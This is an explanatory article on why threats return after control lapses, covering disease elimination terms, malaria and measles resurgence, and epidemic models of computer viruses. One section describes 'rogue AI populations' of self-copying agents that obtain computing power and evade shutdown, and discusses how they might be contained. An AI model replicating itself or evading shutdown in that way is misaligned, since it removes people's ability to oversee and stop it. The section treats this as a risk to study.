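# Resurgence of suppressed threats after control efforts lapse

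## What it means to control, eliminate or eradicate a threat

Many of the things that harm people reproduce or rebuild themselves. Viruses pass from person to person, mosquitoes breed, and malicious software copies itself between computers. Control efforts can often reduce such a threat to a small fraction of its old level without removing the last of it, and what remains can grow again. Measles, malaria and tuberculosis have returned to places where campaigns had suppressed them. So have *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue and yellow fever; the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals; and criminal networks of hijacked computers. The risk of a return depends first on what the campaign achieved, and public health has a set of terms for that.

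### Control, elimination and eradication

In March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting on the science of disease eradication, worked out a scale of outcomes for campaigns against infectious disease. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, gives the definitions, which come to this:

| Outcome | Meaning | Must effort continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Illness falls to a level that people locally accept | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
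| Elimination of a disease | No cases of the illness in a defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of an infection | No infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes, to stop spread from starting again | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere in the world, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

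Tetanus shows why eliminating a disease is defined separately from eliminating an infection. The bacterium lives in soil, so nobody can clear it from a country, but vaccinating mothers and keeping births clean can bring the number of tetanus cases in newborns to zero. With measles, a country can go further and end local spread of the virus, which is what "elimination" usually means. Travellers will still bring the virus in, so vaccination has to continue.

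Control work can stop only after eradication, because until then the infection can return from places where it persists. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, though it does not count as extinct because laboratories still hold stocks of the virus. Health services no longer vaccinate the general public against it, and the savings continue indefinitely. Eradication appeals to donors because they can fund a campaign of limited length instead of a permanent service. Dowdle weighs these advantages against higher short-term costs, a greater risk of failure, and the ease with which war or civil disturbance can interrupt a worldwide programme.

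Dowdle gives three main signs that eradication is feasible: a tool that interrupts transmission, a test sensitive enough to find the infections that could restart it, and an agent that depends on humans and cannot live in other vertebrates or multiply in the environment. An animal reservoir is a serious obstacle, but eradication may still be possible if there are tools that work on the animals too. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases and judged six eradicable. Earlier campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws had failed. For most threats, then, the best available result is control or elimination, and both need continuing work.

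The terms are not quite settled. A later proposal, published by the CDC, the US public-health agency, would replace "elimination" with "regional eradication" and let a region drop its control measures once it no longer faced importation of the disease from outside. Few regions could meet that condition while the disease persists elsewhere and people travel, so most would still have to maintain their control measures under the new name.

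### Reproduction numbers

Whether a threat grows or shrinks depends on how many new cases each case causes. In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases one case causes when nobody is protected and no control measures are in place. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average under the protection and control that exist at the time. Each round of cases is larger than the last when R is above 1 and smaller when R is below 1.

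Without control, an invented disease with an R0 of 4 would spread from one case to 4, then 16, then 64. If a health service blocks 80% of transmissions, R, the average number of new cases each case causes, falls to 0.8. An outbreak of 1,000 cases then shrinks to 800, then 640, and after ten rounds to a little over 100. If the service then cuts back slightly because the disease looks beaten, and blocks only 70% of transmissions, R rises to 1.2 and the count is back at 1,000 about twelve rounds later. If it stops altogether, R returns to 4 and the count passes 1,000 in two rounds.

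R0 stayed at 4 throughout. Cases did fall from 1,000 to 100, but that was no evidence that the disease had become less able to spread. The same is true of malaria, whose R0 depends on how well the local mosquitoes carry the parasite and how long an untreated person stays infectious. Insecticide and drugs reduce both, but only while people keep using them. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012), a review of historical cases, points out that ordinary control activities usually leave the underlying potential for transmission unchanged. That potential can decline, but through slower changes such as economic development or a changed environment.

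The growth in the example cannot continue forever either. As a disease spreads, more of the people a case would otherwise infect are already infected or immune. Eventually each case causes about one new case on average (R is around 1), and the disease settles at a roughly steady level. For malaria, that level will be high in a place with poor housing and mosquitoes that transmit the disease efficiently, and low or zero in a place with few mosquitoes.

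### Resurgence and rebound

A suppressed disease moves back toward that steady level once control weakens. Cohen and colleagues quote J. A. Nájera, who in a 1998 World Health Organization publication called a malaria resurgence "the return to a state of equilibrium which has been disturbed". In this view, the control programme was the disturbance. A pilot project in Pare and Taveta, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, greatly reduced malaria between 1956 and 1959, but the disease was back at its earlier level within three years of the project's end.

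A resurgence is a specific kind of rise in cases. In their review of malaria, Cohen and colleagues counted only upward trends that lasted more than one year or transmission season, in places where control had previously reduced the disease. They excluded an outbreak in Jamaica 44 years after elimination because it did not appear to be a sustained trend, and a rise in the highlands of north-eastern Tanzania because they found no evidence that malaria had been suppressed there before. After these exclusions, they still found 75 resurgences.

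In the same review, "rebound" means that the disease rises above its old level because people have lost their immunity in the meantime. The mechanism is well understood. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022) describes how people in malarial areas build up partial protection through repeated infection, first against severe disease and later against ordinary attacks. A successful programme prevents those infections, so people don't build up the same protection. If the programme then stops abruptly while the mosquitoes are still there, people are exposed to the parasite with less immunity than they would otherwise have had.

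The size of the effect in practice is less clear. The best evidence comes from trials that gave preventive drugs to young children for a limited time. In Burkina Faso, children who had taken the drugs for one season had about 12 per cent more ordinary malaria the following year than untreated children. In Tanzania, infants who had received weekly drugs in their first year had more malaria in their second, including more severe cases. By the age of four, they had had slightly more ordinary attacks in total than untreated children, but fewer severe ones. These overshoots are modest, and whole populations may fare better than young children because many adults built up immunity before the programme began and may keep enough to protect them. Cohen and colleagues call the overshoot "hypothetical".

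Usage varies. Greenwood and colleagues note that many writers use "rebound malaria" for a plain return to the earlier level, and they prefer "delayed malaria" for illness that preventive treatment has moved from early childhood to a later age. The 2012 review's distinction between resurgence and rebound is still worth keeping, because a population that returns to its earlier level of disease keeps the benefit of the years of suppression, while in a rebound extra illness offsets part of that benefit.

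### Botnets and rogue AI populations

Non-living threats can also grow back. A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal operator controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. Police and technology companies fight botnets with takedowns, in which they seize or disable the servers, domains or accounts used to control the network. A takedown does not by itself clean the infected machines, and it seldom puts everyone involved in prison. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, one of the best-known botnets, and made arrests. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on self-copying AI agents, notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year.

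An AI agent here means a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, look at the result and repeat. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "rogue replication" to mean that agents become able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The outcome would be a "self-sustaining population" that outlasts its first members' task and runs without anyone's authorisation. A rogue AI population is such a population, made up of agents outside anyone's control that can obtain computing power and start further agents.

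Such copying could involve a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which fill very large files and which some AI companies have begun to protect from theft. *Personality self-replicators* describes an agent that copies only the text files that give it its character and instructions, about 50 kilobytes in all, and keeps using a model hosted by someone else. This is far easier, but it leaves the agent dependent on companies that could cut it off, at least until models that anyone can download are good enough for the purpose. The essay expects harm on the scale of computer viruses, with lasting losses of money, time and trust, and considers the copying of whole models more dangerous.

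According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, the evaluation group METR judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not have sustained a rogue deployment against a high-priority effort by their company to shut it down. METR added that this could change rapidly. It was considering a company searching for rogue agents among its own. Finding them across the open internet is harder, and Reid and colleagues observe that no single body could enforce a shutdown there.

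That gap in authority is one reason people ask about suppressing such a population rather than removing it. Another is that its members can copy themselves. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at a French AI safety centre, compares a self-funding, self-copying AI to an endemic virus. It argues that complete removal would cost far too much, and that the AI could spread again if it survived in just one place. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a possible swarm of agents, each only modestly capable, that would be hard to eradicate because they were everywhere, copied themselves and adapted.

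Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containment, which stops rogue AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. Relaxing containment before neutralisation is complete restores the conditions that existed before containment. One sure remedy would be to keep some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. In the extreme cases the paper considers, this could mean keeping computer networks disconnected, which Gruetzemacher doubts a society would tolerate unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence.

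Others find the whole scenario unconvincing. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* quotes a commenter who thinks that self-copying AIs would have to live at the fringes of human society, "constantly fighting off the mitigations" used to find them and shut them down. The post raises practical doubts in response, such as whether a cloud company that learned of a rogue AI on its servers would have the legal right to switch it off. But the objection already describes long-term suppression, because a small population of AIs persists under pressure, and it assumes that people will keep the pressure up.

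### What a return needs

A suppressed threat can return when some of it has survived or arrives from outside, local conditions still favour its spread, and the effort that held it down lapses. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2009) identify the first two conditions in *Holding the Line*, where they say the risk of malaria returning after elimination depends on a region's intrinsic potential for transmission and the rate at which new sources of infection arrive. The need for continued effort depends on what the campaign achieved. Eradication removes the source everywhere. Elimination removes it in one region, but it can still come in from elsewhere. Control leaves both the source and the favourable conditions in place, so only continued effort prevents a resurgence.

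A disease that a country has eliminated can be hard to keep out. Malaria returned to the Republic of Korea in 1993 after 14 years without it, and according to the 2012 review, it is widely believed that infected mosquitoes flew in from the north across the Demilitarized Zone.

Most campaigns leave the conditions that favour a threat unchanged, yet a lasting change in them gives the most durable protection short of eradication. Greenwood and colleagues stress that malaria need not resurge after a programme ends if mosquito numbers stay substantially lower or people keep much better access to diagnosis and treatment. Over decades, development can reduce the potential for transmission so far that a country no longer needs active measures.

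A lapse may come from a budget cut, a war, waning attention or a deliberate decision to stop. Resistance can also weaken control without any cut in effort. When mosquitoes become resistant to an insecticide, or parasites to a drug, R can climb above 1 even if a programme sprays as many houses and treats as many patients as before. Holding the disease at the same level then means switching to other chemicals, which often cost more.

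## How fast and how far a threat returns when control is relaxed

A control programme can weaken and still contain the threat as long as R stays below 1. Simple calculations show how much it can weaken, how fast the threat grows once R rises above 1, and the level at which growth stops.

### The threshold and the speed of growth

Suppose control measures block a share c of the transmission that would otherwise happen. Each case then causes fewer new cases, in proportion:

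R = R0 × (1 − c)

The threat shrinks if R is below 1, which requires c to exceed 1 − 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, control has to block more than two-thirds of transmission. Immunity enters the formula in the same way. If a share p of the population is immune, the same share of would-be infections fails, so R equals R0 × (1 − p). The herd-immunity threshold, the immune share above which R stays below 1, is therefore also 1 − 1/R0. It is 67% for an R0 of 3 and above 90% for measles, which spreads far more easily.

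When a population is protected by both immunity and control measures, their effects multiply. If R0 is 3, 40% of people are immune and control blocks half of transmission, then R is 3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.9. If the immune share gradually falls to 30%, R rises to 1.05 and cases start to increase, even though the control programme has not been cut.

In a population with no immunity and the same R0 of 3, a programme that blocks 70% of transmission holds R at 0.9. If it blocks only 50%, R rises to 1.5, and 100 cases grow to 10,000 in a little over 11 generations, where a generation is the time from one case to the cases it causes. If the programme then returned to 70%, cases would take about 44 generations to fall from 10,000 to 100, about four times as long as they took to rise.

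An infection that people pass on within five days gets through 11 generations in two months, while the deadliest malaria parasite would need at least about 11 months. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), a study of why malaria so rarely returns to countries that have eliminated it, puts that parasite's shortest cycle at about a month. A newly infected person can't infect mosquitoes for at least two weeks, and the parasite then takes about two weeks to develop in the mosquito.

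Actual resurgences have often been slower still. Indonesia scaled back its spraying after the United States withdrew its aid in the early 1960s, and Cohen and colleagues report that malaria cases rose from under 6,000 in 1963 to 346,000 in 1973. That is a nearly sixtyfold increase, or about 50% a year. If a generation of infection takes one to three months, the average R was only about 1.03 to 1.11, so a small shortfall in control can cause an increase this large if it goes uncorrected for a decade.

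### Rising harm below the threshold

A cut that stays below the threshold can still do harm if cases keep arriving from outside. If 10 imported cases arrive in every generation, the total in each generation is R times the previous total, plus 10. The total settles at 10/(1 − R), the number that this rule leaves unchanged. The table gives the results for an R0 of 3.

| Share of transmission blocked | R | Local cases per imported case | Steady total per generation |
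|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 9 | 100 |
| About 67.3% | 0.98 | 49 | 500 |
| 50% | 1.5 | No limit | None; cases keep growing |

A cut from 70% to 67.3% eventually multiplies the number of cases by five, even though R stays below 1. The increase is hard to see at first. The total rises from 100 to 108 in the next generation and to 116 in the one after, changes small enough to be mistaken for chance, and it takes about 34 generations to get halfway from 100 to 500. A manager who judged the cut by its first few months would probably conclude that it had done no damage.

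The third column comes from a formula in *How absolute is zero?*, a paper on what malaria elimination means. Each imported case causes R local cases, those cause R² more, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − R). Health officials can therefore estimate R from the ratio of local to imported cases, provided they can tell the two apart. Smith and colleagues report such an analysis for 30 countries that had eliminated malaria and had since recorded 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 local ones. The yearly estimates of R averaged about 0.04, and a few large outbreaks accounted for much of that. Because R in these countries is well below 1, cuts that would be disastrous at an R of 0.9 might make little difference to them.

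### Overshoot after long suppression

The calculations above assume that immunity stays constant. But if infection normally leaves people immune, suppressing it means fewer people become immune. Without control, the susceptible share of the population settles at 1/R0, the level at which each case causes one more. Under suppression, that share rises as children grow up without being exposed.

Take an R0 of 3 and a population in which 90% of people have become susceptible. When control ends, R starts at 2.7. The number of people infectious at one time peaks when only a third of the population remains susceptible, and by then 57% has caught the disease. The epidemic continues past that point, because the many people infectious at the peak go on to infect others. If z is the share of the population that it infects in total, a susceptible person escapes with probability e^(−3z), so

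z = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−3z)),

which gives z = 0.82. One uncontrolled epidemic infects about 82% of the population. Only about 8% of people are then still susceptible, far below the one-third at which the disease could hold steady, and it becomes rare until susceptible people accumulate again.

Whether an outbreak like this cancels the benefit of control depends on how long control lasted. If immunity is lifelong and people live 60 years on average, the susceptible share takes more than a century of complete suppression to rise from one-third to 90%, and the cases prevented in that time would outnumber those in the epidemic. A short suppression can cause more infections than it prevents. One year of it prevents infection in about 1.1% of the population and leaves the same number of extra people susceptible. An outbreak straight afterwards would infect about 2.2%, because it lowers the susceptible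 share to roughly as far below the balance point as it had been above it.

Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020), in *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, used computer models of a city of one million people to study this. In one run, the disease had an R0 of 5 and control halved transmission for a year. Cases fell almost to zero, stayed there for six months after control ended, and then surged. At the worst point, the total number of infections since control began was about 40% higher than it would have been without control. The excess lasted about two years, then the total moved back towards the no-control figure. Across diseases with an R0 below 20 and controls lasting under 20 years, the peak excess ranged from 20% to 60%.

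Halving transmission in that run could not have suppressed the disease permanently, because R in a fully susceptible population was still 2.5. It worked at first because most people were already immune. Even a weak measure pushes R below 1 when a disease is at its steady level, so early success is weak evidence that the measure is strong enough to last.

Hollingsworth and colleagues also modelled ways to spread out twelve months of control. In one plan, the authorities imposed a month of control whenever 200 of the million people were infected. They had to do this more and more often, used up all twelve months within four years, and then faced an even larger outbreak. Vaccines did not produce the effect in these models because they leave people immune.

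The effect has much less support outside models. Overshoots were only modest in the trials of preventive malaria drugs, and Hollingsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a lapse often coincides with war or disaster, when records are poor. They advise planning how a programme will end before starting it, if nobody expects to fund it indefinitely. They do not recommend stopping existing programmes.

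### Reinfection and computer viruses

Other threats leave no immunity behind. A technician can clean a virus off a computer, and the same computer can catch it again the next day. The standard description is the SIS model, named after the sequence susceptible, infected, susceptible. If R is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect while the virus is still rare, then at a later stage some of those targets already have the virus, and the number falls to R times the uninfected share. The virus stops growing when that product equals 1, so the uninfected share is 1/R and the infected share is

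1 − 1/R.

Infections settle at 9% when R is 1.1, 33% when R is 1.5, and 67% when R is 3. They climb to the new level without overshooting it and stay there. Starting from fewer infections delays the rise but does not change the final level.

Kephart and White, two researchers at IBM, applied this model to computer viruses in 1991. Xu, Lu and Xu (2012), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, credit them with starting the study of how such viruses spread. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe the model using a birth rate, at which an infected machine passes the virus on, and a death rate, at which users find and remove it. R is the birth rate divided by the death rate. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, infections rose and levelled off at about 80 machines, as the formula predicts. When the birth rate was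 10% below the death rate, the virus infected a few machines and vanished.

In 1992, a single burst of effort reduced computer virus incidents only temporarily. News reports had warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on millions of computers on 6 March. People queued to buy anti-virus software, checked their machines, and found far more of other viruses than of Michelangelo. White and colleagues saw reported incidents rise sharply in the two weeks before the date, then drop below their earlier level for a few months. They expected the viruses to come back because the clean-up had removed infections without lastingly changing how fast viruses spread or how fast people removed them, and incidents did rise again.

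Lasting declines came from changes in the computers themselves. The Jerusalem virus, which infected program files, was among the most common in 1990. Then users moved to Windows 3.0 and 3.1, which often failed to start on a machine with such a virus, so they had to remove it before they could work. By 1995 the Jerusalem virus had almost disappeared from the several hundred thousand PCs that IBM monitored. White and colleagues, who made anti-virus software themselves, concluded that such software had done much to protect well-run organisations but did not explain the worldwide trends.

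### Networks with highly connected hubs

Real viruses persisted for years while infecting a tiny fraction of computers. The simple SIS model allows that only if R is barely above 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were true of every successful virus.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, examined records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. They found that strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although anti-virus software that could remove them usually appeared within days or weeks. To explain this persistence, they ran the SIS model on a scale-free network, in which most machines have few links but a few hubs have an enormous number. A hub is likely to catch the virus because it has so many neighbours, and it can then infect all of them. In a very large network of this kind, the epidemic threshold vanishes, so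 a virus can persist however slowly it spreads.

A virus that spreads slowly can persist while infecting few machines. In the model, each machine has six links on average. If a virus crosses a given link at 6.5% of the rate at which users clean an infected machine, each infection would cause about 0.4 others on an evenly connected network, and the virus would die out. On the scale-free network, the model's approximate formula gives a steady level of about 1% of machines infected. Halving the rate of spread reduces that to about 0.007%, but the virus still survives. Stronger control of such a network greatly reduces infections but never reaches a point where control can stop. The usual remedy in these models is to protect the hubs (the machines with the most links) first, which can restore a threshold below which the virus dies out. Protecting machines at random does little.

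The result has limits. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a related paper, notes that networks whose hubs are less extreme behave like ordinary ones. Any real network is also finite, so it has a threshold, though possibly a very low one. Lloyd, who later co-wrote the overshoot study, objected that the calculation assumes a cleaned machine can catch the same virus again and spread it, eWeek reported. If cleaning a machine also closes the hole the virus used, the population gains something like immunity.

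Slow spread could also have an explanation other than hubs. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a follow-up by Kephart and White, attributed it to people exchanging software mostly within small circles. That explanation was reasonable for viruses carried on floppy disks, but it fits the later spread by email less well.

### When restored effort is not enough

In the models so far, restoring control to its old level eventually reduces the threat to its old level. This may not happen when treatment capacity is limited.

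A hypothetical infection leaves no immunity and has an R0 of 2. Treatment shortens it enough to lower R to 0.8. Clinics can keep up until 5% of the population is infected, and beyond that they cure people at a fixed rate however many are waiting. The disease still dies out if infections stay below about 9% of the population, because recoveries outnumber new infections. Above that level, infections rise until they level off at 41%.

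Suppose the clinics close when 2% of people are infected. Infections pass 9% after about 1.7 times the length of an untreated infection. If the clinics reopen before then, the disease recedes. If they reopen when 15% are infected, with the same staff and drugs, infections keep rising to 41%. To bring the disease down from there, the clinics would need over two-thirds more capacity than before. Once infections were back below 9%, the original capacity would again be enough.

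Researchers took up the question of limited treatment capacity after the 2003 SARS outbreak, when rising case numbers strained Beijing's health system and the government created a special hospital. Hu, Ma and Ruan (2012), in *Analysis of SIR epidemic models with nonlinear incidence rate and treatment*, studied treatment that increases with the number of patients up to a ceiling. In one of their examples, R is only about 0.5 when treatment is available to everyone, but if the ceiling is low enough, the disease can still persist once it has become common, so getting this R below 1 would not be enough to end it. A cholera model in *Modelling cholera transmission dynamics in the presence of limited resources* produces the same pattern when there are too few hospital beds for the population.

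The disease may also reduce the capacity to fight it. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* (Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues, 2015) adapts the SIS model so that healthy people generate the budget for treating the sick. When treatment costs more than a critical amount, the budget runs out, fewer people recover, and fewer healthy people remain to fund treatment. In simulations on a friendship network of 2,539 American school students, infection held at the ordinary SIS level for a time and then spread to everyone. It could do so even with R below 1 if enough people were infected at the start. The model allows no outside help, so it describes an isolated region or a crisis that is everywhere at once.

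Contact tracing can hold the number of cases steady until new cases exceed what the tracers can handle, according to *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (2020). After that, the epidemic behaves in the long run as if nobody were tracing contacts. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (2020) finds that growth can temporarily become faster than exponential when testing capacity runs short. A small reduction in effort may then have a very large effect that is hard to predict from the recent trend.

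It is unclear how often real diseases have two stable levels, but the most suggestive evidence comes from malaria. Smith and colleagues compared 49 national programmes that had tried and failed to eliminate it with 50 that had succeeded. Malaria resurged in 36 of the countries that failed and in only 4 of those that succeeded, although travellers kept bringing it in. They explore immunity as one possible explanation. Where malaria is common, many people carry the parasite without feeling ill, so they don't seek treatment and stay infectious for months. Where it has been absent for years, hardly anyone is immune, so infected people soon develop a fever, and treatment cures most of them before they infect many mosquitoes. The same place could then sustain either a lot of malaria or none. In one of their simulations, eight years of mosquito control led to lasting elimination, while five years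 in the same setting ended in resurgence.

The countries that succeeded were also richer, with average incomes of $7,598 per person against $2,069, and had more doctors. Wealth doesn't explain everything, since 14 countries stayed free of malaria with lower incomes than the poorest country where malaria returned after elimination. But the immunity explanation is also in doubt. Griffin (2016), in *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, tested it with two detailed models fitted to African data, and neither had a second stable level of malaria at its best-fitting values. Clinics do miss infections in people with immunity, but immunity also lowers the number of parasites in their blood, which makes them less infectious. In one model, some plausible values gave two stable levels, but only if at least 95% of people with symptoms received effective treatment.

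Griffin's result makes it unlikely that routine treatment alone creates two stable levels in most of Africa. It is a weaker challenge to the wider argument about capacity, because Smith and colleagues also stress the teams that trace and treat people around an imported case, and these teams can cope with a few outbreaks but not with hundreds. Even in theory, a capacity limit does not guarantee two stable levels. Song, Du and Lou (2013), in *Different types of backward bifurcations due to density-dependent treatments*, found that a model can have a backward bifurcation, which modellers usually take as a sign of two stable levels, without having two stable levels.

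### What the simple models leave out

The formulas treat every person, mosquito or computer as average, so they can underestimate or overestimate how fast a threat returns. In Griffin's model, some people get many more mosquito bites than others, which makes them more likely both to catch malaria and to pass it on. This unevenness alone makes R0 more than five times as high as it would be if the same mosquitoes bit everyone equally. A national average can also hide local growth. If R is 0.9 for a country but 1.3 in one of its districts, cases will multiply in that district. Local contact can also slow a threat down. White and colleagues found that when people share software only with a small circle, a virus may spread at a roughly constant pace, because many of the machines it reaches are already infected.

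People also avoid contact or demand action when an outbreak becomes visible, which lowers R and makes the peak smaller than in the 82% epidemic calculated above. Hu and colleagues allow for this by letting the rate of new infections level off as cases rise, as earlier modellers did for the 1973 cholera epidemic in Bari, Italy. When cases are rare, people take fewer precautions because they seem unnecessary, and this weakens control.

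Finally, the calculations assume that the threat itself stays the same. This assumption fails when insects become resistant to insecticide or when malware writers change their code. Hollingsworth and colleagues warn that without careful monitoring, an outbreak after years of spraying could be under way before officials realise that the insecticide has stopped working.

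## How measles returns as unprotected people accumulate

Measles vaccine protects most people for life, so those who are already immune stay immune when vaccination falls. Unprotected children born afterwards accumulate at a pace that depends on the number of births. Measles can therefore stay rare for years after vaccination falls, then return in a large outbreak.

### Births and the honeymoon period

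Babies are born with some antibodies from their mothers, but these fade within months. Most countries give the first vaccine dose at around the age of one. A child who misses it stays unprotected until they get a late dose or catch measles, so unprotected children can accumulate while the virus is absent. Two doses are 97% effective, according to the CDC (2026). In a town with 1,000 births a year where 90% of children receive both doses, each year 100 children go unvaccinated and another 27 are vaccinated but not protected. After ten years without measles, the town has nearly 1,300 unprotected children.

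The length of the quiet period depends on vaccination coverage. With an R0 of 15, measles holds steady when one person in 15, or 6.7% of the population, is susceptible. Suppose an epidemic has just lowered that share to 4%, and births add 2% to the population each year. Without vaccination, the susceptible share returns to 6.7% in about 16 months. If 80% of children receive two doses, births add only about 0.45% a year, and the return to 6.7% takes six years. Coverage of 80% therefore only delays the next epidemic, but a health ministry could easily take the six quiet years as proof that it is enough.

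Epidemiologists call this interval the honeymoon period. It is usually longest just after a vaccination programme begins, because nearly all older people caught measles as children and are immune. As they die, the population comes to depend on vaccination alone.

Even when R is above 1, an imported case often doesn't cause a large outbreak. The traveller may recover before meeting anyone unprotected, or may infect only the family. The CDC says most US outbreaks involve six people or fewer, usually in one household. The unprotected group keeps growing until someone brings the virus into a large cluster of unvaccinated people who see each other regularly.

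The ages of recent American patients fit this account. HealthDay (2026) reported partway through the year that about 20% of 2026 cases were in children under five, half were in people aged 5 to 19, and 30% were in adults. If vaccination had lapsed only recently, mainly the youngest children would have been unprotected. An expert quoted by HealthDay concluded that some communities had been under-vaccinated for years.

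### Coverage in a single school

In a school where a share c of pupils have had two doses and each vaccinated pupil has a 97% chance of being immune,

R = R0 × (1 − 0.97 × c).

The table applies this to a school of 500 pupils who mix evenly. Most textbooks put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18.

| Pupils with two doses | Unprotected pupils | R if R0 is 12 | R if R0 is 15 | R if R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
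| 98% | 25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 39 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 92.4% | 52 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 112 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Health authorities usually aim for 95% coverage, but with an R0 of 15, coverage has to exceed 96.2% to keep R below 1. An outbreak that takes hold would infect roughly 11 of the 39 unprotected pupils at 95% coverage, and about 108 of the 112 at 80%.

Nobody knows R0 precisely enough to say which column applies to a given school. R0 depends on how many people meet and how closely, as well as on the virus. In a 2017 review of published estimates, Guerra and colleagues found values from below 4 to above 200. The same vaccination coverage also protects a school less well than a country, where children spend part of their time among adults who are mostly immune. The United States kept measles eliminated for two decades with kindergarten coverage close to 95%.

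A national average can hide schools that are far below the target. If 90 of 100 equal-sized schools have coverage of 98% and the other ten have 68%, the average is 95%. If pupils mix only within their own school and R0 is 15, R is 0.7 in the 90 schools and 5.1 in the other ten, where an outbreak would infect almost every unprotected child. Raising coverage from 98% to 99% in the 90 schools would raise the average without reducing the risk in the other ten.

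Vaccination decisions do cluster in this way. Parents who share a church, a school or a set of beliefs often decide alike, and their children play together. Beauchemin (2026), in *Measles elimination status wiped off the map in the Americas*, traces some of the recent spread to close-knit Mennonite communities, from which the virus reached other areas with low vaccination. In 2025, 70% of Mexico's cases were in Chihuahua, according to Outbreak News Today (2026), although only about 3% of Mexicans live there. CNN reported that one outbreak in West Texas accounted for at least a third of US cases that year.

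### The United States in 1989–1991

American measles cases fell to about 1,500 in 1983, but between 1989 and 1991 the country recorded more than 55,000 cases and 123 deaths. Coverage among children starting school was high because states required vaccination for entry, but many younger children had not yet had a dose, and children under five made up nearly half of all cases. In some of the cities with outbreaks, as few as half of children had received the vaccine by their second birthday.

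The Salt Lake Tribune's *'A very sad moment'* (2026) describes how the federal government responded. A CDC advisory committee recommended a second dose after evidence showed that one dose left some children unprotected. The CDC also found that many of the children with measles had missed vaccination because of its cost, and the government set up the Vaccines for Children programme to provide free doses. Cases dropped steeply, and in 2000 the country declared measles eliminated. The separate effects of the two measures are hard to judge because they came close together, but both reached people whose lack of protection did not show in the school-entry figures.

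### Samoa in 2019

Samoa, a Pacific country of about 200,000 people, had a much sharper lapse in vaccination. Coverage was already low when two babies died in July 2018 after receiving measles vaccine. Nurses had mistakenly mixed the vaccine powder with an expired muscle relaxant instead of water. The government suspended measles vaccination for months, and many parents lost confidence in the vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimate that only about a third of infants received a first dose that year.

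Measles reached Samoa in the second half of 2019, probably with a traveller from New Zealand, which was also having an outbreak. Samoa recorded about 5,700 cases, nearly 3% of its population, and 83 deaths, most of them in children under five. The government declared an emergency, closed schools and made vaccination compulsory. For two days in December it shut down most public services while vaccination teams went door to door, and families who needed vaccine hung red cloth outside their homes. Officials put vaccination coverage at about 95% by the end of the month, and the outbreak subsided.

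The American resurgence grew out of vaccination gaps in particular cities and age groups. In Samoa, the gap covered most of a generation of small children, so measles could spread without depending on local clusters of unprotected people. The outbreak still came more than a year after the suspension of vaccination began, and the months without one gave no indication of how vulnerable the children were.

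### How the Americas lost elimination

In 2016 the Americas became the first region to eliminate measles. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's office for the region, has an independent commission that checks whether countries have kept their elimination status. According to PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, a country loses that status when one chain of transmission, with the same viral genotype and lineage, continues unbroken for 12 months or more. A country can therefore have many outbreaks in a year and keep its status if they come from separate importations and each dies out.

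Canada's outbreak began in New Brunswick in October 2024 and spread to several other provinces. PAHO withdrew Canada's measles elimination status in November 2025, and the region lost its status as a result. On 17 November 2026, PAHO also withdrew the status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. A commission had found that a single lineage had circulated in each country for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

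| Country | Elimination status | Confirmed cases in 2026 | Deaths | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Not withdrawn | 32,566 | 36 | 22 August |
| Mexico | Lost November 2026 | 12,607 | 18 | 22 August |
| United States | Lost November 2026 | 6,943 | 12 | 3 December |
| Canada | Lost November 2025 | 1,117 | 0 | 22 August |
| Bolivia | Lost November 2026 | 82 | 1 | Mid-July |

The August figures come from PAHO's *Situation Report #10* (2026), and Bolivia's from a risk assessment by PAHO (2026). Guatemala had by far the most cases but kept its elimination status, while Bolivia lost its status with very few, because the rule depends on how long a chain of transmission lasts, not how many people it infects. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reported that PAHO had confirmed 58,213 cases and 82 deaths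 across the region by 13 November. The region had 15,152 cases and 29 deaths in all of 2025.

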